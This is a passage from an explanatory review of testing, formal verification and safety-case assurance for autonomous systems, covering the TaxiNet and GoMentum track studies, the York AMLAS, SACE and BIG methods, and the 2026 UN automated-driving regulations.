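Fremont and colleagues then plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also failed when the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway. Scores there fell to around −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres off course. On the airport map, another runway crosses at that point, and in the simulated images the crossing obscured the runway markings.

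The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the camera's view shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make the shadow fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they ran clear-sky simulations, changing only the time of day, then repeated them with shadows switched off, which would be impossible at a real airport. Without shadows, the large swings in afternoon performance disappeared.

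They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. All of these runs met the specification, so the failures came from the network, not the controller.

To retrain the network, they used the Scenic program to generate new images, keeping the size of the training set the same.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
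|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random draws from the program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread draws | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra emphasis on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the crossing remained difficult. Even the last version typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding more examples of a known failure could also make the network worse. Adding 20% more images of all kinds to the first retrained network's training data raised its success rate from 82% to 85%, but adding the same number from the crossing alone lowered it from 82% to 73%. Emphasising hard cases had worked better in the earlier Scenic study, where a car detector became much better at recognising overlapping cars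 without getting worse at other cases.

These percentages depend on the probabilities in the program. The original program started 20% of runs between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, the stretch around the crossing. The version that emphasised the crossing started 50% there. Suppose a network succeeds in 20% of runs from that stretch and 90% of runs from elsewhere. Its success rate is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 90% = 76%

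under the first program, and

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%

under the second, although the network is the same. So the original 55.2% is not the rate at which TaxiNet would have succeeded at a real airport, where aircraft don't usually start 8 metres off the centreline. The retrained networks also had an advantage, because their training images came from the same program as the tests. The improvement is real for the conditions in the program, but it is weaker evidence about conditions that the program leaves out, and the study did not include a real runway. Fremont and colleagues acknowledged that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

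### Taking the tests to the track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used the hesitating-pedestrian program to choose tests for a real car. The researchers came from two Californian universities, a motoring association and LG Electronics. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site near San Francisco. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from January 2019.

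The specification required the car's centre to always stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The car violated it in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests. The researchers chose seven tests for the track: two failures (F), three "marginal" cases that passed but had parameters close to those of failures (M), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S). On the track, a motorised pulley pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. Only about one in 50 tests picked at random from the program would have been a simulated failure, so choosing tests by simulation saved a great deal of effort.

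| Test case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The two cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and the car hit the dummy in one of those runs. The five cases that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%). These are percentages of runs, although the paper's introduction describes them as percentages of test cases. Both unsafe cases produced at least one unsafe run, and four of the five safe cases produced none.

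The simulated verdicts came before the track runs, so the runs could have contradicted them, whereas the BERT 2 team tuned their simulator to trials they had already run. If the verdicts were unrelated to the track results, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. The exact rates are much less certain. The Wilson intervals are about 31% to 86% for 5 out of 8 and 70% to 99% for 14 out of 15. Even these ranges are too narrow if repeated runs of the same case tend to give the same result.

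The simulator was much worse at predicting how safe a safe case would be on the track. M3 had the second-largest distance in simulation, yet one of its three track runs was a very near miss. M1 had the smallest simulated distance of the five safe cases, but on the track the car stayed at least 7 metres from the dummy. The researchers had classed M3 as marginal because similar tests failed, and in this case that classification was a better indication of risk than the simulated distance.

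The score could also be misleading because it used the distance from the car's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, but the side is 0.95 metres away. A pedestrian 2.5 metres from the centre is therefore about 40 centimetres from the bumper if in front of the car, and about 1.5 metres from the bodywork if beside it. The collision happened at a measured distance of 2.06 metres, while in another run the distance fell to 1.58 metres without a collision. Fremont and colleagues planned to measure between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian in future.

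Some of the differences between simulation and track came from the equipment. For example, someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To separate such errors from those of the simulator, the researchers worked out the actual timings from recordings of four track runs and re-simulated each run five times with these timings. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two recordings in position or timing. Shifting a path by one second or moving one point by one metre gives a distance of 1. This measure serves the same purpose as RoboStar's two tolerances.

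The track and simulated paths were between 5 and 11 apart on this measure. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4, because the driving software did not behave identically each time. With a mismatch of 5 metres, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 metres away to guarantee a distance of 2.5 metres on the track. In all seven cases, it came much closer than that. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was good enough to find tests but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

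They also replayed the six unsafe runs to look for causes. In the run that ended in a collision, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second beforehand. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. We can infer little from the failure rates about the driverless taxis of 2026, but a test of the perception software alone would miss faults like indecision over a hesitating pedestrian.

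### Scenario tools and transfer since 2020

Engineers now have several ways to write families of scenarios. OpenSCENARIO is the industry standard. According to *VAST* (2026), OpenSCENARIO 1.x describes fixed scenarios, while version 2.0 added constraints that can define a range of scenarios. The VAST toolchain uses Scenic instead, because probabilities and constraints are central to the language. It connects Scenic to Autoware, another open-source driving system, and to the simulator AWSIM to test cars that use continually updated maps and messages from their surroundings. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) builds on OpenSCENARIO's newer language and combines a logic solver with motion planning and runtime monitoring.

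*ScenicRules* (2026) is a driving benchmark that combines Scenic scenarios with specifications that have several objectives. This is closer to real driving than checking a single distance, since a car may have to leave its lane to avoid a collision. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares large and small language models at writing driving scenarios as code. Like the temporal formulas that language models write, these programs need checking, because a program can run without errors and still describe the wrong situation.

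Research on transfer from simulation has moved towards measuring how useful an imperfect simulator is. Badithela and colleagues used paired trials in 2025 to show that simulations reduce the number of real trials needed only if simulated and real scores are correlated. Across all 23 track runs in the 2020 car study, the closest distances in simulation and on the track correlate at about 0.5. That correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two failing cases and the rest. Among the 15 runs of safe cases, it is about −0.3, so the simulator would have helped little in estimating how much room the car leaves in ordinary, safe encounters.

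### The verified-AI programme

Scenic and VerifAI grew out of a wider research programme. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) set the goal of designing AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical specifications. Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and all three are hard to write down for a system that learns. The paper describes five challenges and proposes a response to each. The two 2020 studies followed some of these proposals more closely than others.

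| Challenge | Proposed response | In the 2020 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list everything in the environment that matters | Work out which assumptions are enough for safety, and monitor them during operation | Scenic programs stated the assumptions, but nothing monitored them in operation |
| Nobody can define "pedestrian" mathematically | Specify the behaviour of the whole system instead | Limits of 1.5 and 2.5 metres |
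| Learned components are too complex to model directly | Find simpler abstractions, and have components explain their outputs | The researchers tested the network from outside and found the causes by experiment |
| Exact verification is often impossible | Use random sampling and numerical scores | Falsification with VerifAI |
| Training does not ensure that a system meets its specification | Use counterexamples in the design, and add checks during operation | Retraining TaxiNet on cases like those it had failed |

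The second response avoids one of the hardest problems in the pedestrian example, because an engineer can require the car to keep its distance from a pedestrian without writing a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. In simulation, the computer has the pedestrian's position and can check the requirement directly. On a real road, a monitor has to rely on sensors, so it must first recognise the pedestrian.

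The first response is the most ambitious and the furthest from these studies. Suppose engineers could show that a car is safe whenever the road is dry and no one steps out within 20 metres. The car could then monitor those conditions and slow down when they no longer hold. Seshia and colleagues had derived such conditions only in simple cases. They thought it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to build a driving system that is correct by design, and recommended combining checks before release with monitoring and a simpler, verified backup system.

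### Is testing the only realistic way?

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the Turing Award for helping to invent model checking, is more sceptical about proof. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue that simulation and testing remain "the only realistic approach for global validation", meaning validation of a whole system. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) had taken a milder position in *Autonomics*, holding that simulation, testing and formal verification each give incomplete assurance and so have to complement one another.

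The 2023 argument is partly mathematical. Model checking works for a fixed set of components, but in traffic the number of vehicles, their positions and the ways they affect one another keep changing. For systems with an arbitrary number of components, many verification questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. A system can also fail even when each of its components is safe. For example, if four cars reach a four-way stop together and each correctly gives way to another, they may all wait forever.

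Undecidability means that no program can settle every such question, but it still allows a proof about a particular system. Seshia and colleagues also cite undecidability, and conclude that researchers should look for easier classes of problem or accept incomplete methods such as falsification. A stronger reason for doubt is that a proof about a whole car would need an accurate model of how its learned perception software behaves on every kind of street, and nobody has one.

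The two camps recommend much the same tools, and much of their disagreement is about terminology. Sifakis and Harel propose a simulator, a scenario generator and a monitor whose results influence the next scenario, which is essentially how VerifAI works, and they mention Scenic as an example. They accept proofs about components and want a trusted monitor that can hand control to a simpler, trusted system. Seshia and colleagues count simulation guided by a formal specification as a kind of formal verification. By that definition, the TaxiNet study used formal verification, but Sifakis and Harel would call it testing.

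Falsification is designed to find failures, and VerifAI found them easily in both studies, but Sifakis and Harel are more concerned with what engineers can conclude when tests stop finding failures. They reject the idea that a low accident rate per simulated mile comes close to guaranteeing safety, since some miles test far more than others. They want a rigorous measure of how much of the range of situations the tests have covered, but acknowledge that none exists for autonomous systems. One of their suggestions is to group scenarios that should give the same result and test only one from each group. This can be risky with a neural network. Testing TaxiNet only in the morning would have missed its problem with shadows, even though taxiing at 11 am and at 2 pm under a clear sky might seem equivalent.

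The approaches also differ in how they treat learned components. Sifakis and Harel suggest "relative verification", in which engineers verify the conventional parts of a system on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. In the TaxiNet tests, researchers ran a similar check by giving the controller the aircraft's true position, and it passed every time. Yet the complete system failed in almost half of its runs. Relative verification would have correctly cleared the controller but revealed nothing about the learned part that was causing the failures.

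Some recent work tries to include both kinds of component. *ScenicProver* (2025), by Seshia, Fremont and others, is a framework that verifies systems with learned parts one component at a time and gives its results as probabilities. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) also works by components, using statistical model checking, which estimates from sampled runs how likely a system is to meet a specification. Both are meant to provide more than a list of failures, but an estimate from sampled runs applies only to the distribution of scenarios the runs came from.

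## The York safety-case methods: one argument over many kinds of evidence

In a safety case, engineers connect proofs, simulation results and track measurements with a written argument, since no formula combines them. They state what they claim about the system, give their reasons, and attach each result to the claim it supports. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it isn't. Engineers have long used safety cases in nuclear power, rail and defence, and the United Nations' 2026 rules for automated driving legally require manufacturers to produce them.

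Researchers at the University of York have developed methods for writing safety cases about learned components (AMLAS), whole autonomous systems (SACE) and the wider ethical effects of AI (the BIG argument). All three build on a notation that Tim Kelly developed at York in 1998.

### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a tree. Yan and colleagues list its six main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications record the conditions and reasons behind them. Here is a small example, written as a list, for a pavement delivery robot:

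- Goal 1: The robot is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian.
  - Context: It travels at up to 6 km/h on mapped pavements in daylight. "Acceptably unlikely" means less than one collision in 5,000 encounters.
  - Assumption: Nobody deliberately jumps in front of it.
  - Strategy: Argue separately about the robot's decisions, its behaviour in many situations and the accuracy of the simulator.
  - Justification: Staging thousands of encounters with real people would be slow and dangerous.
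  - Goal 2: The planner always commands a stop when the perception software reports a person within 3 metres.
    - Solution: A proof from a model checker.
  - Goal 3: The simulated robot meets the collision limit.
    - Solution: 20,000 simulated encounters without a collision.
  - Goal 4: The real robot stops within 20 centimetres of where the simulated one does.
    - Solution: A field trial with 200 encounters.

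By the 3/n rule, 20,000 simulations without a collision support an upper limit of about one collision in 6,700 encounters. The 200 real encounters could support a limit no lower than about one in 67, so they can't establish Goal 1 directly. Their purpose is to show that the simulator is accurate enough to rely on. The proof covers every report the planner could receive, including combinations that never occurred in simulation.

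The notation doesn't check whether Goals 2, 3 and 4 are enough to establish Goal 1, and in this example they aren't. The context doesn't exclude rain, and if the field trial took place on dry days, it provides little evidence about stopping in the rain. A reviewer who notices this can ask for wet-weather trials or a narrower claim. A person still has to look for the gap, but it is easier to find in a list like this than in three separate technical reports.

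The York methods supply patterns, which are ready-made arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. They also mark steps that engineers should justify with a further argument, such as a reason to believe the list of hazards is complete.

### AMLAS: the learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a learned component into six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these stages with a car's stop-sign detector.

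1. Scoping. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out what the detector must contribute. It must detect any stop sign on the car's path within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames.
2. Requirements. They translate this into something a machine-learning developer can measure. In the example, a score that combines missed signs, false signs and position errors must reach 0.90, including in fog, in glare and when something hides half the sign.
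3. Data. They specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning. They train several candidate models, choose one and record why. One model may miss fewer signs but report more false ones.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers test the model on new data that over-represents difficult cases. They can sometimes add a proof, for example that fog below a certain density doesn't change how the model classifies any image in the verification set.
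6. Deployment. They repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which may store the model's numbers less precisely, and plan how to monitor the detector in use.

Engineers may go through the stages several times. If verification reveals a weakness in fog, they may have to collect more foggy images or change the requirements.

Much can go wrong in the translation at stage 2. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold rarely captures safe performance, yet their example uses one. A detector could reach that threshold, 0.90, by locating signs very accurately while missing too many of them. The original 95% requirement is also ambiguous. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that never detects one sign in twenty could pass. The 2021 guidance translates a requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing into a requirement that the boxes the software draws around them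 be at most 10% larger than necessary. A detector that draws no boxes would satisfy this, so engineers need another requirement for missed pedestrians. AMLAS requires engineers to justify the translation as a separate claim, where reviewers can raise such objections.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an independent application of AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that following all six stages produces 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models from their account. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

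### SACE: the system in its surroundings

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains where those requirements come from. Engineers define the conditions in which the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and write a "safe operating concept", which limits the system's behaviour to prevent those scenarios. They then derive requirements, justify the design and look for new failures the design could introduce.

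The last two of SACE's eight stages are the most relevant to a single framework. Stage 7 covers operation outside the intended conditions. If the delivery robot may not operate in heavy rain, engineers have to show that it recognises heavy rain, leaves autonomous operation safely and keeps the risk low until someone collects it. This argument is a separate branch of the safety case, so a team can't meet its obligations just by declaring rain out of scope.

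The York team revised Stage 8, which covers verification, in July 2026. The new pattern sets out what engineers must show to use a test (including a simulation) or a proof as evidence.

| For a test | For a proof |
|---|---|
| The system passed | The tool proved the formal properties of the model |
| The tests cover the requirement well enough | The properties capture what the requirement means |
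| The test set-up resembles the real system and its surroundings | The model resembles the real system and its surroundings |
| The testers worked in a trustworthy way | The analysts worked in a trustworthy way |

Engineers often report the first row and leave out the others. The faulty handle position that RoboStar's eight checks missed belongs in the second row. The inspection rover's route planner belongs in the third, because the proof was about a simplified version of it. Using the pattern would not have revealed either problem by itself, but it would have required someone to write down why eight properties were enough.

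SACE also requires a verification strategy that explains how tests and proofs work together, but gives no general rule for combining them. It takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. Although the top claim covers the system's whole operational life, the guidance leaves out safety management after release.

### The BIG argument: safety among other concerns

A delivery robot could meet its collision limit and still film everyone it passes, or detect wheelchair users less reliably than other people. In March 2025, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) published the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, a structure that includes such concerns. It is meant to balance safety against other ethical issues such as privacy and fairness, integrate the social and technical evidence, and stay grounded in established safety practice.

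The top-level argument is an ethical one about who benefits from the system, who bears the risks and whether people keep control over their own choices. Safety is one part of that argument, and SACE and AMLAS supply the more detailed safety arguments beneath it. For the robot, an average of one collision in 5,000 encounters would no longer be enough if wheelchair users faced one in 500. The structure makes this kind of trade-off visible, but it can't be used to determine how much privacy or convenience to give up for a safer robot.

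The BIG argument also extends to general-purpose AI models. Developers of these models have to look for dangerous abilities that nobody specified, and some now publish risk reports.

### From hazard to evidence: wildfire alerts

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a planned system of eight small satellites that would watch for fires in Oregon. Each satellite would use a neural network to examine its images and send a short text alert to the ground, which is much quicker than sending the images.

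The two hazards are that the fire service misses a real fire or is sent out on a false alarm. To control the first, the system must find 95% of active fires and locate them within 200 metres. To control the second, it must raise no more false alarms than FIRMS, NASA's existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. The network has to meet its requirements on every type of land in scope, including cities.

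The developers trained the network mainly on 2018 images of South America. An automatic rule had labelled the fires, sometimes mistaking intense heat in cities for fire. In the developers' own test on 1,000 image tiles, the network missed eight fires and raised no false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it found 99.2% of fires, but they divided the eight misses by the number of tiles, not the number of fires.

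A team from another organisation then chose images from places such as Tokyo, New Zealand and North Dakota, without telling the developers which ones contained fires. The network failed on every urban image, raising many false alarms, which the faulty labels may explain. It also gave the wrong location for one fire outside the cities, and the researchers could not explain why. They recommend recording in the safety case that the network is unsuitable for urban areas.

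The network had not yet flown, so the final evidence came from simulated satellite passes over Oregon that used real images. The researchers had no reliable record of which fires were burning when the satellite took each image, so they judged the network's 921 detections by eye, using three levels of strictness.

| Standard | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 (0.4%) | 27 (2.9%) |
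| Critical | 7 (0.8%) | 96 (9.4%) |

The network easily met the limit on missed fires by all three standards. Hawkins and colleagues report that it "marginally missed" the false-alarm limit by the critical standard and met it by the other two, but the 96 false alarms by the critical standard were nearly twice the limit of 52. A bigger flaw is that the limit is the monthly average for the whole United States, where FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month, while the test covered passes over one state. Relative to the number of detections, the network raised almost three times as many false alarms as FIRMS by the moderate standard and nine times as many by the critical one.

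Readers can find these problems because the safety case links each number to a requirement and each requirement to a hazard. The researchers still call the result a compelling safety case.

### UL 4600: a standard for the reviewer

The York methods show engineers how to build an argument. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is more useful for checking whether they have left something out. It requires a safety case but allows any clear notation. It includes long lists of topics, covering hazards and common mistakes, and engineers have to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't set an acceptable accident rate or prescribe a road test.

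UL 4600 also requires independent assessment of the safety case and requires developers to keep checking, with measurements, whether its claims hold after release. SACE largely leaves both to others, and it recommends reading the two documents together. UL 4600's long checklist helps with hazards that somebody has met before, while SACE's analysis of a particular system's decisions has a better chance of finding new ones, though neither can show that the list of hazards is complete.

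### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator might want to know how confident to be in the top claim. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate this from the confidence in each piece of evidence. One uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor assign part of their belief to "don't know" instead of dividing it all between true and false.

Suppose that an assessor judges a simulation campaign to support Goal 3 with a belief of 0.8, leaving 0.2 for "don't know". A second campaign in a different simulator earns the same score. If the two are independent, the combined belief is

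1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96,

and a third such campaign raises it to 0.992. But if all three simulators use the same faulty model of the robot's brakes, the second and third add very little. The fitted models in the BERT 2 handover study had the same weakness. The formula needs independent evidence, and engineers seldom know how independent their evidence is.

Other methods take a weighted average when a claim depends on several smaller ones. A safety case might cover 25 hazards, with 0.99 confidence that engineers have controlled each of 24 and no confidence that they have controlled the last. The average is 0.95, which looks reassuring even though the last hazard could kill someone.

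In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the published methods and found that they could give implausible results. Proponents had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. A safety case can still use other kinds of numbers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), for example, breaks a safety target for the whole system into targets for its components and keeps re-estimating the key quantities. Operating data can show that a predicted failure rate is wrong, but it is hard to say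 what evidence could do the same for an argument's score of 0.96.

### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what people already believe. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will naturally collect evidence that it is. She recommends that they try to show the system is unsafe instead.

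The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The wildfire study is far more open about its failures, but it describes 96 false alarms, against a limit of 52, as a marginal miss, which is the sort of generous reading we would expect from Leveson's argument.

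One reply is to record doubts in the argument itself. Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and the 2021 version of the GSN standard includes notation for challenges. In the delivery-robot example, a reviewer could attach "the field trial took place only in dry weather" to Goal 4. The doubt would stay there until someone answered it with evidence or narrowed the claim. This works only if someone has the time and incentive to think of serious doubts. A team could also fill its diagram with doubts that are easy to answer.

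Independent review addresses the incentive more directly, and the wildfire study offers some evidence that it helps. The developers' own test produced no false alarms, but the outside team found that the network failed in every urban image. However, *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the criticism that safety cases are very hard to review effectively and can create false assurance.

Defenders also point out that the bias would remain if safety cases were abolished, since engineers can fill in a checklist just as complacently. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". Safety cases can also accommodate Leveson's preferred approach. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) starts with STPA, a method she helped to develop for finding ways that a system's controls could fail, and builds the safety case from the results.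 Engineers then look for dangers before they argue that the system is safe, which seems the right order. There is little experimental evidence on how much any of these measures reduces the bias.

### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but the system's software, surroundings and users change. In a dynamic safety case, engineers link claims to measurements taken while the system is in use and decide in advance which results will trigger a review.

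Suppose a safety case for a delivery robot claims no more than one late detection of a pedestrian per 10,000 kilometres. After 50,000 kilometres, the operator would expect at most five on average, but records 12. If late detections happen independently at the claimed rate, the chance of 12 or more is about one in 180. The claim is probably false, and engineers can follow the links in the argument to every higher claim that depends on it. They might lower the robot's speed limit while they look for the cause.

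However, the log has to contain the right events. If the robot never detects someone, it may not record anything, so the operator needs another source, such as complaints or a person reviewing samples of video.

Recent work covers several parts of this process. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says monitoring is essential when a system's environment will change, and recommends logging any violation that would invalidate the safety case. Engineers can use STPA to trace a change or an incident to the parts of the argument that need revision. RoboStar's tools can replace old verification results automatically. Paterson and colleagues describe Denney and Pai's framework for autonomously taxiing aircraft, in which monitored indicators trigger recovery measures. Leahy and colleagues regard dynamic assurance cases as a step towards systems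 that can assess whether their own verification still applies.

People still do much of the work of writing and updating safety cases. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which concerns driving software that combines vision, language and action in one model, belongs to a line of work in which researchers write safety cases by hand. One example of an update in practice comes from medicine, where a team applied AMLAS to software that helps to diagnose prostate cancer and is already in clinical use. Paterson and colleagues report that deployment revealed a hazard the designers had not identified, so the team had to return to its hazard analysis. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue, an error that an indicator counting only correct diagnoses would have missed.

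## The 2026 United Nations rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that make the safety case a legal requirement for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. The rules combine the safety case with audits of the manufacturer, three kinds of test, and monitoring after release. This combination makes them the broadest attempt so far to put a single framework into law.

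The rules come as two instruments because countries regulate vehicles differently. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator investigates if something goes wrong. UN Regulation 185 is for countries with type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for the others. The technical content is largely the same.

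Neither regulation has changed much on the road yet. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The Global Technical Regulation works only through national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, each party should start the process of adopting all or part of that regulation, or explain in writing why it can't.

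### What the manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which the company finds and controls risks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, explains that this system covers development, production and use, and that internal and external auditors check it periodically. If a supplier changes the software in a radar unit, for example, the system should ensure that somebody tells the driving-software team and that somebody decides which tests to repeat.

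The safety case must then show that the particular driving system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. Under Regulation 185, the type-approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the Global Technical Regulation, a designated assessor may review it instead, depending on the country (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

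The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and must cover three kinds of situation. In a nominal situation, traffic is normal and everything works. In a critical situation, the car must act promptly to avoid a crash or reduce its severity. In a failure situation, part of the system, such as a sensor, has broken. The manufacturer must explain how it found and selected its scenarios, including those in which the car should stop safely instead of continuing.

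*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the paragraphs of Regulation 185 that address how many scenarios are enough. The manufacturer must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD is the operational design domain. The assessor checks whether the three kinds of testing together provide enough coverage, so the manufacturer can use simulation to fill a gap in the track tests if it can justify doing so. Foretellix also says that miles driven are not evidence, but none of the paragraphs it quotes goes that far.

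The manufacturer chooses the categories, and the coverage figure depends heavily on them. Suppose a team divides its domain into 4 road types, 3 kinds of weather, day and night, and 9 kinds of encounter with other road users. If it tests all 216 combinations, it can report 100% coverage. But if it has left out a tenth kind of encounter, such as stopped school buses, there are really 240 combinations and it has tested only 90% of them. An assessor can discover the omission only by questioning the list of categories.

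The authority may also run its own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission proposal on how to choose them. The assessor can start from the claims in the safety case, use simulation where the tools are suitable, and include conditions at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. Because these tests can target the weakest part of the safety argument, even a few can be useful, but they provide weak statistical evidence. A car that passes 20 randomly chosen versions of a scenario could still fail in almost 14% of all versions, at 95% confidence.

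### When a simulation counts as evidence

Most of the coverage has to come from simulation, so the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) had already set detailed rules on this for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in car parks. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

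The 2022 version of the EU regulation sets out five properties to assess in a simulation toolchain: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. A manufacturer establishes them roughly as follows.

1. It records which version of each tool produced each result, where the input data came from, and what experience the team has.
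2. It describes the toolchain's assumptions and known limits, and considers how much harm an error in the simulation could lead to.
3. It verifies the software by looking for coding mistakes, estimating numerical errors and finding out which inputs affect the results most.
4. It validates the toolchain by choosing measures such as stopping distance, comparing simulated values with physical tests, and stating the remaining uncertainty.

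Suppose a manufacturer repeats 30 simulated emergency stops on a track. On average, the simulated car stops 0.3 metres further from the obstacle than the real one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the manufacturer wants to claim a real clearance of at least 1 metre in all but about one stop in 40, it needs a simulated clearance of roughly

1 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.1 metres.

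This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the 30 stops represent the others, including any on wet roads.

A simulator is therefore credible only for a particular use. The one in the GoMentum track study, for example, was good enough for choosing track tests but not for supporting a claim about clearance. Likewise, under guidance from the University of York, simulation can justify less road testing only after validation. Some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, according to the guidance, because known hazards are much easier to simulate than unknown ones.

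The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers in the United States, objects that the UN provisions on simulation are too prescriptive. It complains in particular that the January 2026 draft covers the qualifications of individual employees, and wants assessors to check the reliability of the outputs instead. Checking outputs is better where physical data exist. But for situations too dangerous to stage, there is little to compare the outputs with, so the competence of the people who built the model becomes part of the evidence.

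### Monitoring after release

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit, describes prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles also need a recorder that stores safety-related data from the driving system.

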